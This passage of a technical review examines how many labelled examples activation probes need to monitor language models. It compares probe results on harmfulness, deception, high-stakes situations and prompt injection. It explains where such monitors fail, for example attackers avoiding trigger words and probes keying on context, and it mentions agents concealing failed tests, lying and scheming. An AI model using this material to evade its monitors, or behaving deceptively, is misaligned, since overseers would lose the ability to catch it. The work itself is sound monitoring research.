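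Developers can also use the laws to estimate whether adding labels or using a larger model is the more efficient way to reach a target error. In one example, the 7B model had an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels. The laws predicted that it would need 14,900 labels to reach 0.13, while the 14B model would need 7,230. The two options require about the same computing, measured as parameters times labels, but this measure leaves out the cost of labelling. If each label requires an expert investigation, halving the number of labels matters far more than the extra computing. The comparison is useful only when the developer can choose which model to monitor, and a team with a model already in service usually can't.

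### Why other studies find good probes with a few dozen examples

Before relying on their own datasets, Wu and Wei ran probes on 26 public safety datasets. For 14 of these, they could also score a bag-of-words classifier, which uses no language model and is based only on which words and two-word phrases occur. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. On the same 14 datasets, the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B had a median AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels. The label law predicts an AUROC of 0.51 on Truth for the same probe, model and number of labels.

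Wu and Wei conclude that probes often do well with few labels on public datasets because the words alone are enough to predict the label. This is likely, though the evidence is indirect. The bag-of-words classifier learned from far more than 32 labels, so its score shows that the words can predict the label, but not that the probe used them. Some of these words are also legitimate evidence. A monitor for abuse, for example, should respond to abusive words.

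Probes can sometimes learn from few examples even when the test controls for topic. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations written by language models. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair the same prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that only recognises the topic of the prompt would score at chance. Even so, 80 examples brought the probe within a few hundredths of its final AUROC. Half the gain typically took 22 examples, compared with 164 for a probe that detects whether a reply follows the user's instructions. The paired replies can still differ in most of their words, so wording could help the probe more than it would in a minimal pair. Each probe also used a separate labelled set to decide when to stop training. For harmful replies, this set had 290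 examples, which are not counted in the 80.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe for whether a model should call an external tool had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.89 with 90 labels, across six models. With 900 labels, the range was 0.89 to 0.96. These results look far better than Wu and Wei's on Truth but are close to theirs on General harm.

Truth is a harder case because two studies of it appear to disagree. Checkervarty notes that the truthfulness probes in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800. They were trained on a diverse collection of datasets, so the total number of examples was larger than 10.

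Probes may also need more labels when a dataset includes facts the model hasn't learned, because the model's activations then don't indicate whether those statements are true. Wu and Wei deliberately included obscure people and places in Truth. They built Sycophancy from the same pairs, but kept only those that a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, judged correctly, which was about one in eight. On the 72B model, Sycophancy needed 780 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.90, against 2,900 for Truth. The two datasets also differ in format, so unlearned facts may explain only part of the gap.

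Tyagi and Heimersheim similarly filtered their data. They kept only emails that the model correctly classified as spam or not spam, and only honesty questions that it answered correctly when not pressured to lie. For honesty this is reasonable, since a model that doesn't know the answer isn't lying when it gets it wrong. But a monitor for harmful requests will also have to classify requests that the model misunderstands, and results on filtered texts may overstate its performance on those.

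Finally, Wu and Wei fitted their laws on base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training (post-training) as assistants. Checkervarty probed instruction-tuned models, as did Tyagi and Heimersheim in their honesty experiments. Post-training can make truth much easier to read. Wu and Wei tested this effect with the last-token probe on the Instruct versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. The laws fitted on the base models predicted too high an error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. In the fitted curves for the 7B model, about 68 percent of the distance from chance to the floor remains after 32 labels for the base version, compared with about 29 percent for the Instruct version.

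With 1,000 labels, post-training also lowered the error of the 7B OLMo-3 model from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16. This may be because the probe reads a chat-format token just before the assistant's reply. A post-trained model has learned to gather the information needed for its reply at that point, while a base model has had less training to do this. The advantage may not hold everywhere. With a million labels, two newer post-trained Qwen models had errors about 0.005 higher than the size law for base models predicts.

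### Which kind of dataset is closer to real monitoring?

In ordinary traffic, most harmless conversations look nothing like harmful ones. A probe needs very few labelled examples to separate requests for recipes or spreadsheet help from a request for malware. In this respect, public datasets with obvious differences in wording are closer to real monitoring than minimal pairs are.

Whether a monitor is usable depends on how it handles near misses, the harmless conversations that closely resemble harmful ones. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day, of which ten are harmful and 1,000 are near misses, such as security professionals discussing an attack. A probe that can't distinguish harmful conversations from near misses at all, but separates them perfectly from everything else, has an AUROC of about 0.9995. Yet to catch all ten harmful conversations, it has to flag nearly all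 the near misses too, so about 99 percent of its alarms are false. Minimal pairs test whether a probe can make this distinction, while a typical public dataset may contain too few near misses to reveal the problem.

Minimal pairs are even more relevant when there are attackers, because attackers can choose their words. A probe that depends on words like "hack" or "untraceable" will miss a request that avoids them. Wu and Wei banned a list of such words from the harmful side of their General harm dataset, so a probe has to work without them. But a dataset made entirely of near misses exaggerates the difficulty. Real harmful requests don't come paired with harmless ones that differ by seven words, the median in General harm, and a monitor can legitimately use topic and context.

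A developer could therefore use results from public datasets to estimate how many labels a probe needs to filter out ordinary traffic, and results from minimal pairs to estimate how many it needs for doubtful cases. Neither gives the number of false alarms to expect in deployment. Wu and Wei refit their laws to the share of positives missed at false positive rates of 1 and 0.1 percent, and the fit was about as good as for the error. But those false positives all come from the harmless examples in minimal pairs. The false positive rate on real traffic depends on how common near misses are, which varies between services.

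Wu and Wei also have no fitted laws for the all-layer probe on post-trained models, which are the models developers deploy. They have not settled how to apply the laws to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Two such models had errors between those expected for their total and active parameter counts, somewhat closer to those for the total.

The balance of labels matters most for a rare concept. Wu and Wei's datasets contain as many positive examples as negative ones, so their smallest training set, 32 labels, has about 16 positives. Their curves don't cover a developer with five positives and thousands of negatives, but the calculation for round Gaussian clouds gives a rough conversion. In that calculation, the noise in a difference-of-means probe depends on 1/n₊ + 1/n₋. This equals 4/D with *D* balanced labels and 1/n₊ with unlimited negatives,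 so n₊ positives are equivalent to about 4n₊ balanced labels. It would take eight positives to match 32 balanced labels. Three or five positives, which would count as 12 or 20, are therefore below the range that Wu and Wei measured, even with unlimited negatives.

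## Is it better to have more examples or more kinds of example?

A developer who can label only 60 examples could choose 60 of one kind, or ten of each of six kinds. Most of the evidence favours the second choice. A probe needs only a handful of examples to learn one kind, and more examples of that kind may add little to its accuracy on the others. The choice matters less for some concepts, where training on one kind is nearly enough for the probe to recognise the rest.

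### Three concepts with different needs

Checkervarty compared three concepts: whether a conversation concerns a high-stakes situation, whether an assistant's reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each of the fourteen test sets covers a different kind of conversation, with four sets for high-stakes situations, four for harmful replies and six for instruction following. The high-stakes kinds are chatbot conversations, medical documents, doctor-patient dialogues and records of an AI agent calling tools. Each instruction-following set covers a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

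Four language models wrote the training examples. Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 of these, with eight random draws at each size, and repeated the experiment on the activations of four other models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The next step was to fit a curve to each set of results:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here A(n) is the AUROC with *n* training examples, *L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches, and *k* is the curve's steepness. The half-gain size, *m*, is the number of examples at which the AUROC is halfway from *L* to *U*, because the denominator is 2 when *n* equals *m*.

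The median half-gain size was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. On the largest model, when the prompt used to generate the examples described the kinds in the test sets, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.06 for the high-stakes and harmful-reply probes. For the instruction-following probes, it lowered AUROC by between 0.08 and 0.21. The concept alone explained about a third of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale), while the writing model, probed model and prompt together explained less than a tenth.

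A small half-gain size doesn't mean the probe ends up accurate. On the tool-calling test set, high-stakes probes had almost finished improving by 80 examples, but their average AUROC was only 0.82 with 590.

### Testing whether one kind covers another

Instruction following has six kinds and the other concepts have four, which is too small a difference to explain a sevenfold gap in half-gain size. Checkervarty therefore tested how far examples of one kind help with the others. Take the doctor-patient dialogues as the target. The test uses a training set in which every example has a label for its kind, and traces three learning curves on the target's test set:

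1. Train only on doctor-patient dialogues.
2. Train on the whole mixed set.
3. Train on the mixed set without its doctor-patient dialogues.

Two statistics compare these curves, and a third needs no learning curve:

- *R* is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the target's own kind. If R is 5, it takes five mixed examples to do the work of one example of the right kind.
- *G* is the AUROC gain without the target's own kind, as a share of the gain with the whole mixed set. It measures what the other kinds can provide by themselves.
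- *T* is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on examples of the other kinds from the same collection.

Checkervarty ran the test on generated examples and again on real ones from the same sources as the test sets. The medians were:

| Concept | Examples | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixed set | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
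| High-stakes | real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Harmful reply | real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Instruction following | generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Instruction following | real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

(The mixed sets have smaller half-gain sizes than the 22 and 164 above, probably in part because these curves start at two examples instead of ten. R is the median of many separate ratios, so it need not equal the ratio of the medians beside it.)

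When all the examples are of the right kind, the half-gain size is only 7 to 17 for every concept, and half of those examples are positive. The concepts differ much more when the set mixes kinds. For high-stakes situations, a mixed example helps almost as much as one of the right kind. For instruction following, the mixed set needs about five times as many examples, close to the six times expected if examples of one kind didn't help the probe with any other. This lack of coverage accounts for much of the gap between instruction following and the other two concepts, 79 percent with generated examples and 66 percent with real ones, measured on a logarithmic scale.

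In a rough comparison on the real examples, training on several kinds also used examples more efficiently than training on one. Probes trained on about 67 examples of one instruction-following kind typically had an AUROC of 0.63 on the test sets for the other kinds. Even if such a probe were perfect on its own kind, its average over all six would be about 0.69, whereas probes trained on 80 mixed examples averaged 0.79. For high-stakes situations, the concept for which probes generalize best between kinds, probes trained on a few hundred examples of one kind typically reached 0.87 on the others, which gives an average of at most about 0.90. Probes trained on 80 mixed examples did equally well.

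One kind of example can also cover another without being covered by it. A probe trained on real examples of unjustified refusals was near chance on every other instruction-following kind, but probes trained only on those other kinds made 85 percent of the usual gain on refusals. A developer therefore has to ask which kinds the available examples cover, and these may not be the kinds that would cover them.

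### A rule for budgeting examples

The half-gain size of a mixed set should be roughly the need for one kind multiplied by R. If a concept has *K* kinds, R should be about 1 when they substitute for one another completely and about *K* when they don't substitute at all. Measuring R takes learning curves on test sets, which a developer may not have. T is easier to obtain, since it takes only a training set with labelled kinds. It equals 1 when a probe transfers perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance on the other kinds. Checkervarty draws a straight line between these two cases:

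R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction following, with K = 6 and T = 0.80 on generated examples, the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3.0. For high-stakes situations, with K = 4 and T = 0.98, it gives 1 + 2 × 3 × 0.02 = 1.12.

The high-stakes estimate is close to the measured R of 1.2. Multiplying the estimate by the seven examples needed for one kind gives a half-gain size of about 8, which matches the measurement. The estimate for instruction following is too low, at 3.0 compared with a measured R of 5.3. Multiplying 3.0 by the 11 examples needed for one kind predicts a half-gain size of 33, but the mixed sets needed 117. With real examples, T falls to 0.59, so the rule estimates R at 5.1 and predicts a half-gain size of about 87, compared with a measured size of 75.

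Generated examples may make transfer look too easy because the same model wrote them all. When Checkervarty tested the same instruction-following probes on the real test sets, T dropped from 0.80 to 0.66. Putting 0.66 into the rule raises the estimate of R to 4.4. But this correction doesn't work in general. For high-stakes situations, T drops to 0.80 and the estimate rises to 2.2, well above the measured value.

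On individual test sets, the rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R in 12 of 14 cases with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones. T also ranked the three concepts correctly, but it didn't show which kinds within a concept would need the most data. A developer can use the rule to judge whether to plan for tens of examples or hundreds, but for little else.

Its inputs are uncertain too. On 143 of the 424 curves with a measurable gain, the 95 percent interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. The ranking comes from a single-author study of three concepts and one type of linear probe. *K* depends on how the developer divides the concept. With T at 0.80, the rule gives 2.2 for four kinds and 3.8 for eight, although finer divisions would probably also raise T, since neighbouring kinds would be more alike. The seven examples also don't include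 the separate labelled set used to decide when to stop training.

### Breadth for truth and for cyberattacks

Much of the advice to prefer breadth comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), whose probes classify answers as correct or incorrect. A logistic probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 82 percent accurate on new questions from that set but averaged 54 percent on eight other datasets, where chance is 50 percent. Training on 41 datasets from 14 types of task raised accuracy on the same eight datasets to about 70 percent, although the training data included none of their three types of task.

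Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added tasks. Each new task also brought more examples, but the extra examples can't explain much of the improvement, because the same probes did about as well with ten examples per dataset (410 in all) as with 800 (32,800 in all).

Even 41 datasets did not cover every kind of task. On XSum, a set of news summaries, the logistic probe was 64 percent accurate without any summarisation examples in training and 90 percent when the training data included XSum itself. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for tasks like this, so the probe may have gained some of that accuracy by detecting GPT-4's style.

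Kramár and colleagues concluded that probes for harmful cyber requests need both diverse training data and a suitable design to generalise broadly. For example, an attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88 percent of attacks inside very long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced this to 1.3 percent, but training cost 22 times as much. Their chosen design, which averages over short windows and takes the maximum of those averages, missed 3 percent after training on short prompts alone.

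When two kinds of example differ mainly in length, a better way of combining token scores can therefore replace most of the extra data. This didn't work for every difference, since the same probe missed 26 percent of attacks that unfolded over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such attacks.

### Kinds of deception

Deception looks more like instruction following than like high-stakes situations. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three datasets, each with 1,200 training examples. One contains false answers to factual questions, given on instruction, and another contains lies told in a role-play. The third comes from MASK, where the model's answer contradicts its apparent belief. In the largest Gemma 3 model, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on its own dataset. Across datasets, the results ranged from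 0.77 down to 0.15:

| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means that the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Adding more factual-question examples is unlikely to fix that, however many there are. But some of the failure may have occurred because the probe learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than deception itself. In 29 to 41 percent of the factual-question examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly, and the probe flagged these as readily as actual lies.

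Varied training examples helped much more with changes of style. Kumar's probes for the largest model fell to chance when the model answered in styles such as slang or sarcasm. Adding four other styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on styles absent from training to 0.98. Training on a few styles thus generalized to many others, whereas training on one kind of deception did not generalize to another.

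Two kinds of example can share a direction even when probes transfer poorly between them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, transferred well to one another in Llama-3.3-70B. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But one linear probe trained on all the types together, including these lies, did well on every type, so a shared direction existed even though no single type of example was enough to find it. Because the joint probe had seen every type in training, its success does not show that it would detect a new one.

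Cosine similarity between two probes' directions is a poor predictor of whether they will transfer. In Checkervarty's data, the difference-of-means directions for different kinds of example were almost perpendicular for all three concepts, including high-stakes situations, where transfer was excellent. Ying and colleagues gave more weight to directions along which the test activations vary, and their weighted similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity.

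Adding variety also helps only if it is the right kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on factual statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction. The choice of instruction explained 71 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5 percent. Adding statements about more subjects would therefore have made the dataset look more diverse but helped little.

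Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for each specific threat instead of looking for a universal one. Across ten test datasets, their best general probe had an average AUROC of 0.72, and the best type-specific probe for each dataset averaged 0.80. The 0.80 is a best case because they picked each type-specific probe after seeing its test result.

### When all the positives come from one incident

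Suppose a developer has ten positive examples, all from one incident in which an AI agent concealed a failed software test. These may be enough to train a probe that detects another agent concealing a failed test. But they give little evidence about whether the probe would detect a model that lies to please its user, and ten more excerpts from the same incident would not change this.

Even detecting similar cases may be harder than the figure of 7 to 17 examples suggests. Each of Checkervarty's kinds contains many separate conversations, but excerpts from one incident may share a user, a codebase and a set of tools. The probe may then learn those details instead of the concept.

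The developer can't measure T with real examples, because that takes at least two kinds. One option is to list other forms the behaviour could take, have a language model write examples of each, and test the incident probe on them. The test should also include generated examples of the original kind for comparison. If the probe misses those too, the cause may be the change in writing style rather than a lack of coverage. If it detects those but misses the other kinds, the developer needs examples of the kinds it missed. A single positive from an unrelated incident would then probably help more than another excerpt from the first.

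This approach still depends on somebody thinking of the other kinds. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to flag unsafe conversations, using about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as scheming and lying about tool calls. At a low false positive rate, these guard models caught 39 percent of failures of the excluded kinds on average. Adding detectors that flag any conversation unlike the training data raised this to 45 percent.

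## Can abundant negative examples make up for missing positive ones?

Abundant negative examples can partly make up for missing positive ones. For a difference-of-means probe, unlimited negatives help about as much as doubling the number of positives. They help more if the method uses them to learn how harmless texts vary. But a probe trained with ordinary negatives can learn to detect whatever is unusual about its few positives, even if that has nothing to do with the concept.

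### What extra negatives do to the noise

If the two classes are round Gaussian clouds, the noise term is 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. When these numbers are equal, the term is 2/n₊. Unlimited negatives would halve it to 1/n₊, the same reduction as doubling the number of examples in both classes.

The table gives the results for the earlier illustration, with 4,096 noisy dimensions and class means 6 standard deviations apart. Recall is measured at a 1 percent false positive rate.

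| Positives | AUROC, equal negatives | AUROC, unlimited negatives | Recall, equal negatives | Recall, unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 14% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | 84% | 96% |

For a probe trained on ten positive examples, unlimited negatives nearly double recall, but the probe still misses almost three quarters of the instances of the concept. The first hundred or so negatives provide most of the improvement and raise the AUROC to 0.88.

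Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that when positives are rare, the precision of logistic regression's estimated weights depends on the number of positives, however large the whole dataset is. A researcher can discard most of the negatives with almost no loss of precision, as long as the rest still far outnumber the positives. Cutting them to the same number as the positives does reduce precision. The proof assumes that the number of positives grows large while the number of weights stays fixed, so it doesn't strictly apply to ten positives and 3,584 weights.

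### Learning how harmless texts vary

The difference of means uses the negatives only for their average. Thousands of negatives can also show how much activations vary in each direction, which is the information that linear discriminant analysis needs. Owen (2007) showed that logistic regression uses this information too. If the positives stay fixed and the number of Gaussian negatives grows without limit, its weights approach

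w = Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

where x̄ is the average of the positives, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and covariance of the negatives. The positives don't have to be Gaussian, because only their average matters. Ten positives therefore give the same weights as ten copies of their average. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) extends this limit to a wider family of linear classifiers.

The covariance can make a large difference. In a hypothetical layer with 4,096 dimensions, one direction holds 99 percent of the variance and the others each have a variance of 1. The class means are again 6 apart, but not along the dominant direction. With ten positives and unlimited negatives, the difference of means has an AUROC of about 0.50, because chance differences along the dominant direction outweigh the real difference between the classes. Owen's formula divides each direction's difference by its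 variance, which brings the AUROC back to 0.89.

Real datasets fall short of this limit. Three thousand negatives can't determine a covariance matrix for 3,584 entries, so linear discriminant analysis still needs shrinkage, though less than it does with ten examples. Logistic regression without a penalty has such a limit only when the classes overlap, and may approach it very slowly even in one dimension. The variance formula in Goldman and Zhang's *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2022) implies that estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 27,000 negatives if the positives average two standard deviations from the negative mean, and about 8 million if they average three. A developer with well-separated classes may therefore do better to estimate the mean and covariance and use them directly in Owen's formula.

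Even a perfect covariance estimate wouldn't remove the need for positive examples. In *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017), a classifier that knows the exact covariance still falls to chance accuracy when the dimensions far outnumber the examples of either class, as do the classifiers Fan and Fan studied.

The negatives also can't show how the positives vary. For two Gaussian classes, the direction with the highest AUROC depends on the sum of their covariances, and ten positives say little about theirs. Statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. Xie and Qiu claimed in 2007 that imbalance harms linear discriminant analysis when the classes have different covariances, a claim that *Do unbalanced data have a negative effect on LDA?* calls vague, if not misleading. Xue and Hall (2015) later took up the question again in *Why Does Rebalancing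 Class-Unbalanced Data Improve AUC for Linear Discriminant Analysis?*

Negatives are most clearly useful for setting the probe's threshold. If 30 of 3,000 negatives score above it, the false positive rate is probably between 0.7 and 1.4 percent. With only ten negatives, a developer couldn't tell a rate of 1 percent from one of 10 percent. The negatives should come from the traffic the probe will monitor, and none of them should have been used to train it.

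### Experiments with one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes trained with few positives and many negatives on two tasks. In the first, probes on Gemma-2-9b, an open Google model, classified emails from the Enron-Spam dataset, with 1,750 legitimate emails as negatives. In the second, probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct detected dishonest answers in MASK, with 340 negatives. For comparison, they trained the same probes with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

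They repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data, using settings fixed in advance. The 13 probe designs included linear probes with several kinds of pooling, attention probes, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to represent each activation with a few of its many thousands of features.

The table shows how much the additional negatives changed the results, averaged over the five designs with the highest AUROC. The SMS rows are for the email probes tested on text messages.

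| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

On emails and MASK, the gain in AUROC nearly disappears by 50 to 150 positives. The formula predicts a smaller gain once the probe is already good. But the gain in recall on MASK is slightly larger at 50 to 150 positives than at 1 to 10.

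The SMS results are less favourable. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra emails raised AUROC slightly but lowered recall. With more positives, they lowered both. The probes may have learned features of legitimate email that text messages lack, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The spam experiments compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models had the clearest advantage with 1 to 10 positive examples, but on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than the 4-billion one. Tyagi and Heimersheim probed only one layer of each model, so some of the differences may come from the choice of layer.

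### Giving the classes equal weight

In ordinary logistic regression, 1,750 negatives contribute far more to the loss than five positives do. A weighted loss corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by

weight = total number of examples / (2 × number in its class)

Each of the five positives then has a weight of 175.5 and each negative about 0.5, so one positive counts as much as about 350 negatives. Another option is weighted sampling, which draws the positives more often during training. The two methods minimise the same loss on average, but sampling adds randomness. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that the weighted loss worked better for linear and sparse-autoencoder probes. Wang also found that repeating positives a random number of times can make the estimated weights less precise.

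Weighting can't add information about the positives, and it increases the influence of a mislabelled one. The examples' weights add up to the number of examples, so going from five examples of each class to five positives and 1,750 negatives makes the loss about 175 times larger relative to a fixed penalty on large probe coefficients. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from weaker regularisation. Tyagi and Heimersheim also compared probes after tuning the penalty, but they tuned it on a separate pool of labelled examples, which a developer with few positives wouldn't have.

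On emails, attention probes instead had lower AUROC with the additional negatives and often had high recall when trained on balanced data. This may be partly because the listed settings for attention probes include no class weights.

### Are these probes reliable?

Tyagi and Heimersheim first presented the study at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop as *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. The later title calls such probes reliable, a stronger claim than the experiments support.

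Tyagi and Heimersheim tested only two tasks, and they describe one of them, spam, as a relatively simple concept for current models. They also kept only examples for which the model knew the right answer. They averaged their results over ten divisions of the data, but a developer has only one set of positive examples, and a probe trained on that set may perform worse than the average.

The test sets were half positive and half negative. This doesn't distort AUROC or recall at a fixed false positive rate, but it hides how many of a probe's alarms would be false when positives are rare. Suppose a probe catches half of all positives at a 1 percent false positive rate. On a balanced test set, about 98 percent of its alarms are correct. If only ten conversations in a million are harmful, about one alarm in 2,000 is correct.

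The study provides evidence that with fewer than about ten positives, adding ordinary negatives usually improves detection on new examples from the same source. It doesn't show that the resulting probe is good enough to deploy or that the improvement carries over to other sources.

### When ordinary negatives teach the wrong distinction

If all the positives share an unusual context, a probe can separate them from ordinary traffic by detecting that context. Suppose a developer's only examples of a misbehaving agent come from a test environment that never appears in ordinary traffic. Two directions are enough to show the problem:

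- Along the misbehaviour direction, the positives average 2 units above the negatives, which have a variance of 1.
- Along the test-environment direction, the positives average 1 unit above the negatives, which hardly vary there and have a variance of only 0.01.

The difference of means gives these directions weights of 2 and 1. Owen's formula divides those weights by the variances, which gives 2 and 100. A harmless transcript from the test environment then scores 100 points above the average negative, while misbehaviour outside it scores only 4 points above. The same correction that removed the noise from a dominant direction now turns the probe almost entirely into a detector of the test environment. Adding ordinary negatives only provides more evidence that the environment is rare. A detector fitted to negatives alone has a similar weakness, because it flags anything unusual.

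Probes on image models make similar mistakes. The false positives in *Probing the Probes* (2025) suggest that a probe for buildings responds to sky and a probe for cars responds to roads.

The remedy is to add hard negatives, which resemble the positives in everything except the concept. Here, they would be harmless transcripts from the same test environment. The weight on the environment drops from 100 to 9 if they make up a tenth of the negatives, and to about 2 if they make up half. Logistic regression can respond to a smaller share of hard negatives, because negatives far on the correct side of the boundary add almost nothing to its loss compared with hard ones near it.

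### What hard negatives can and can't fix

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, measured how hard negatives affect probes on six open models. The probes checked whether an AI agent had just read text containing an attacker's instructions. In the usual training data, the negatives are other moments from the same attacked runs, so they differ from the positives in position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. A classifier that used seven statistics about position and length, and no activations, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

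They added two kinds of hard negative. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the attack. A look-alike contains a harmless notice in the attacker's formatting. The table shows the share of each kind that the probes wrongly flagged at the default threshold, in applications from the training data. The figures are medians over the six models, and the classifier is the same in every row.

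| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
| With the same number of clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

The type of negative mattered much more than the number. For each model, the clean twins came from only 111 to 139 distinct moments, while the usual data had more than 12,000 negatives. Each type mainly reduced false alarms on examples of the same type. Training on twins did little to reduce false alarms on look-alikes, and probes trained on look-alikes still flagged many twins. A developer therefore has to work out which features the positives happen to share and find negatives with those features.

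Hard negatives can also reduce detection. In applications it wasn't trained on, Kale and Vishwanath's full method flagged 58 percent of attacks written without special formatting, compared with 95 percent for a standard probe. When they set each probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of the new application's normal tool outputs, the full method caught 74 percent of successful attacks and the standard probe caught 87 percent. These probes were trained on thousands of positive examples, so the experiment doesn't show how the same negatives would affect a probe trained on five.

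Hard negatives remain difficult even after a probe has trained on similar examples. Kramár and colleagues had experts collect harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. After training on such requests, the probe the researchers selected still flagged 6.7 percent of new ones, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary short prompts. When choosing the threshold, they weighted errors on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as errors on hard negatives. Ordinary conversations are far more common, which helps explain this choice. In a million conversations that include 1,000 hard negatives, these rates would produce about 7,000 false alarms from ordinary conversations and 67 from hard negatives.

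### Finding hard negatives in ordinary traffic

A developer can use the probe itself to find hard negatives. *Positive and Unlabeled Learning through Negative Selection and Imbalance-aware Classification* (2018) describes one such procedure for classifying proteins. It trains a classifier on all the positives and an equal number of randomly chosen negatives, adds the negatives that the classifier is least sure about, and repeats both steps until it reaches a set number of negatives. For a safety probe, the developer could also add the harmless conversations that the probe scores highest.

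Somebody should check the highest-scoring conversations before labelling them negative. If ten conversations in a million are harmful, a random sample of 3,000 will probably contain none, so the developer can safely label the whole sample negative. But the 100 highest-scoring conversations could include several of the ten, and labelling those negative would train the probe to ignore the cases it is meant to catch. Labelled correctly, they would be especially valuable. For a difference-of-means probe with five positives and 3,000 negatives, adding a sixth independent positive reduces the noise about 100 times as much as adding unlimited negatives would.

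## Can a language model write the missing examples?

A language model can write extra positive examples, and they often improve a probe. In experiments on spam, adding one generated email for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real emails, but adding many more generated emails made most probes worse. A developer with no real positives can also train a probe entirely on generated text. Generated text is less reliable when the generator can't depict the rare behaviour accurately, or when the monitored model's activations during the behaviour depend on whether someone requested it.

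There are three common ways to generate examples with a language model. Upsampling starts from a few real positives, and generation from a definition starts from a written description of the concept. To make instructed contrast pairs, a developer tells the monitored model itself to show a behaviour and then to avoid it.

### Upsampling from a few real positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested upsampling on their spam task, starting with between one and ten real spam emails. Their generator was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The procedure repeats four steps:

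1. Show the generator all the positives so far, both real and generated.
2. Ask for up to five new spam emails that differ in structure from the existing ones and don't just swap keywords.
3. Reject the batch if it has the wrong number of emails or repeats an existing one word for word.
4. Add the batch to the positives, and continue until the set reaches its target size.

The check in step 3 only catches exact copies. Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to each other.

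Averaged over the five best probe designs, doubling the number of positives in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1 percent false positive rate by 0.104. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made most probes worse, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that these probes had begun to learn the generator's style.

The paper's main text gives doubling as the best amount, but a figure caption gives tripling. Both could be true, because the text refers to the five best designs and the caption to an average over all 13.

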